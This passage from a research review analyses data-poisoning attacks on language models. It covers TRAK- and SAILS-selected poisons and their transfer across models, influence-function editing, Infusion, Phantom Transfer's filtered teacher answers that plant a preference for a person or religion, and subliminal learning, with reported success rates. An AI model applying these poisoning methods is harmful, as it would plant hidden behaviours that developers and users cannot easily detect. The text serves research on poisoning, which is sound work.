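Optimising the poisons for a higher score widened the gap between score and success. Starting from a set that TRAK had selected, Muhamed and colleagues replaced tokens in one poison whenever this raised its score. The score roughly doubled in all three settings, but while attack success rose from 38% to 69% for refusal, it stayed between 9% and 13% for the other two. Giving the attacker more examples to choose from can have the same effect. On the much smaller SmolLM-360M, enlarging the pool from 900 to 50,000 requests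 raised the TRAK scores of the selected sets while their success fell from 36% to 16%. Both experiments used the victim's own model as the surrogate, so an attacker with a different surrogate would also face the disagreement between networks described in the example with weak features.

### Poison sets on other models

Muhamed and colleagues also tested whether sets chosen on LLaMA-3-8B work on nine other models, five from the LLaMA family and four from other developers. For each model and setting, they compared the best of ten sets chosen by SAILS with the best of ten random sets, using the loss on triggered prompts. The SAILS sets did better on six of the nine models for refusal, four for command and six for compliance.

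The selected sets won 16 of the 27 comparisons. If each comparison were a coin flip, they would win at least 16 about 22% of the time, so the advantage on other models may not be real. Some wins were tiny, such as a loss of 0.590 against 0.591 on Gemma-2-9B, while the worst defeat was large, 0.438 against 0.006 on Mistral-7B. The selected sets won 9 of 15 comparisons within the LLaMA family and 7 of 12 outside it, so these counts give no sign that they transfer better to related models. Because SAILS predicts success from the text alone, the comparison tests whether effective wording transfers, not whether gradient alignment does.

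In a second experiment, which did use gradients, Muhamed and colleagues computed TRAK scores separately on ten models and tried each model's selection on all ten. No model's own selection was the best one for it in any of the three settings. Muhamed and colleagues conclude that such scores are model-specific and do not yield selections that transfer.

The result gives little reason to think that other models' scores are better than a model's own, because it compares one selection with the best of nine others. If the source of the scores made no difference, a model's own selection would come first one time in ten, or about three times in the 30 combinations of model and setting. If the combinations were also independent, the chance of it never coming first would be about 4%. The result is good evidence, though, that a model's own scores have no clear advantage, which they should have if they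 measured the poisons' effect on that model well.

### Influence functions as a guide to editing

Luo and colleagues found a similar weakness in influence functions, using four language models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. They ranked fine-tuning examples by their estimated influence on how readily a model declines to answer unanswerable questions. They then deleted the top or bottom 2.5% of examples or doubled their weight. Influence functions are meant to predict the effects of such changes, but the results were unstable and sometimes went in the wrong direction.

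Rewriting the answers in the same examples worked much better. When Luo and colleagues replaced the answers with refusals, the models refused more often, and the effect was larger and lasted longer than when they rewrote randomly chosen examples. The scores were therefore useful for choosing which examples to edit, even though they did not predict the effect of changing an example's weight.

Infusion, a 2026 poisoning attack by Rosser and colleagues, uses influence functions to select existing training examples and alter them. It resembles gradient matching with the curvature correction added. According to Luo and colleagues, it changes behaviour reliably only in image models, and its effects on transformers and language models fade as training continues. The correction evidently does not solve drift. Influence functions describe a small change around one set of trained weights, and a victim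 model moves further from those weights as it trains for longer.

### Poisons that cross families without gradient matching

Poisons can transfer between architectures without gradient matching. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) made poisons by instructing a teacher language model to love a certain person, country or religion while answering ordinary requests as briefly as possible. They deleted every answer in which search patterns or another language model detected a reference to the subject or a positive feeling towards it. The remaining data looked like a dataset for teaching short answers.

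Models trained on these answers still picked up the preference. The attack worked in nearly all combinations of two teachers, four victims and four subjects, and the victims included models from three developers. In a further test, Draganov and colleagues used Gemma-3-12B as the teacher for three more victims. They asked each victim 50 variants of "Name your favourite ..." and recorded how often it named the subject:

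| Victim | Ronald Reagan | Catholicism |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-12B | 6% | 38% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74% | 40% |
| Qwen3-14B | 96% | 12% |

Victim models trained on answers from a teacher without the instruction never named either subject. For Reagan, the effect was far stronger on Llama and Qwen than on a newer model from the teacher's own family, but the order differed for Catholicism.

Nobody computed a gradient on a surrogate to make these poisons, so their transfer between model families does not by itself show that alignment on a surrogate carried over to the victim. The poisons must still have been aligned with the desired behaviour on the victim for part of the training, because small steps could not otherwise have lowered the loss on that behaviour. Almost any successful attack therefore involves alignment on the victim, but it remains uncertain whether the attacker's work on the surrogate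 produced it.

The transfer in Phantom Transfer more likely comes from the content of the text, which different models interpret in similar ways. One of the pro-British answers that a filter caught lists "Bin liners", a British term, among things people forget to buy for a party, and the filter may have missed weaker hints of this kind. Rewriting every answer with another model did not reliably remove the pro-British preference, which suggests that the preference does not depend on the exact wording. By contrast, JPEG compression stopped the gradient-matching poisons of Chen and colleagues.

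An earlier effect, subliminal learning, behaves differently. Here a teacher model passes a preference to a student through data that seems unrelated to it, such as strings of random numbers. Draganov and colleagues cite a test in which the effect almost disappeared when the teacher was GPT-4o and the student was a Qwen model. They note that this fits the explanation that the effect requires the teacher and student to start from the same weights. If so, data can carry a preference through features that are specific to one network and do not transfer, as in the example with weak features.

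Phantom Transfer is an imperfect control for gradient matching because its poison budget is much larger. In the main experiments, all the training data was poisoned, so no clean examples counteracted the poisons. When Draganov and colleagues mixed in clean answers, the effect depended on the share of poisons rather than their number, with 2,000 poisons among 5,000 examples working about as well as 4,000 among 10,000. A small average alignment can be enough when every example contributes to it. The image attacks poison only 0.1% to 1% of the training data, so each poison must have a much larger effect, and ordinary content that different networks process similarly might not be enough.
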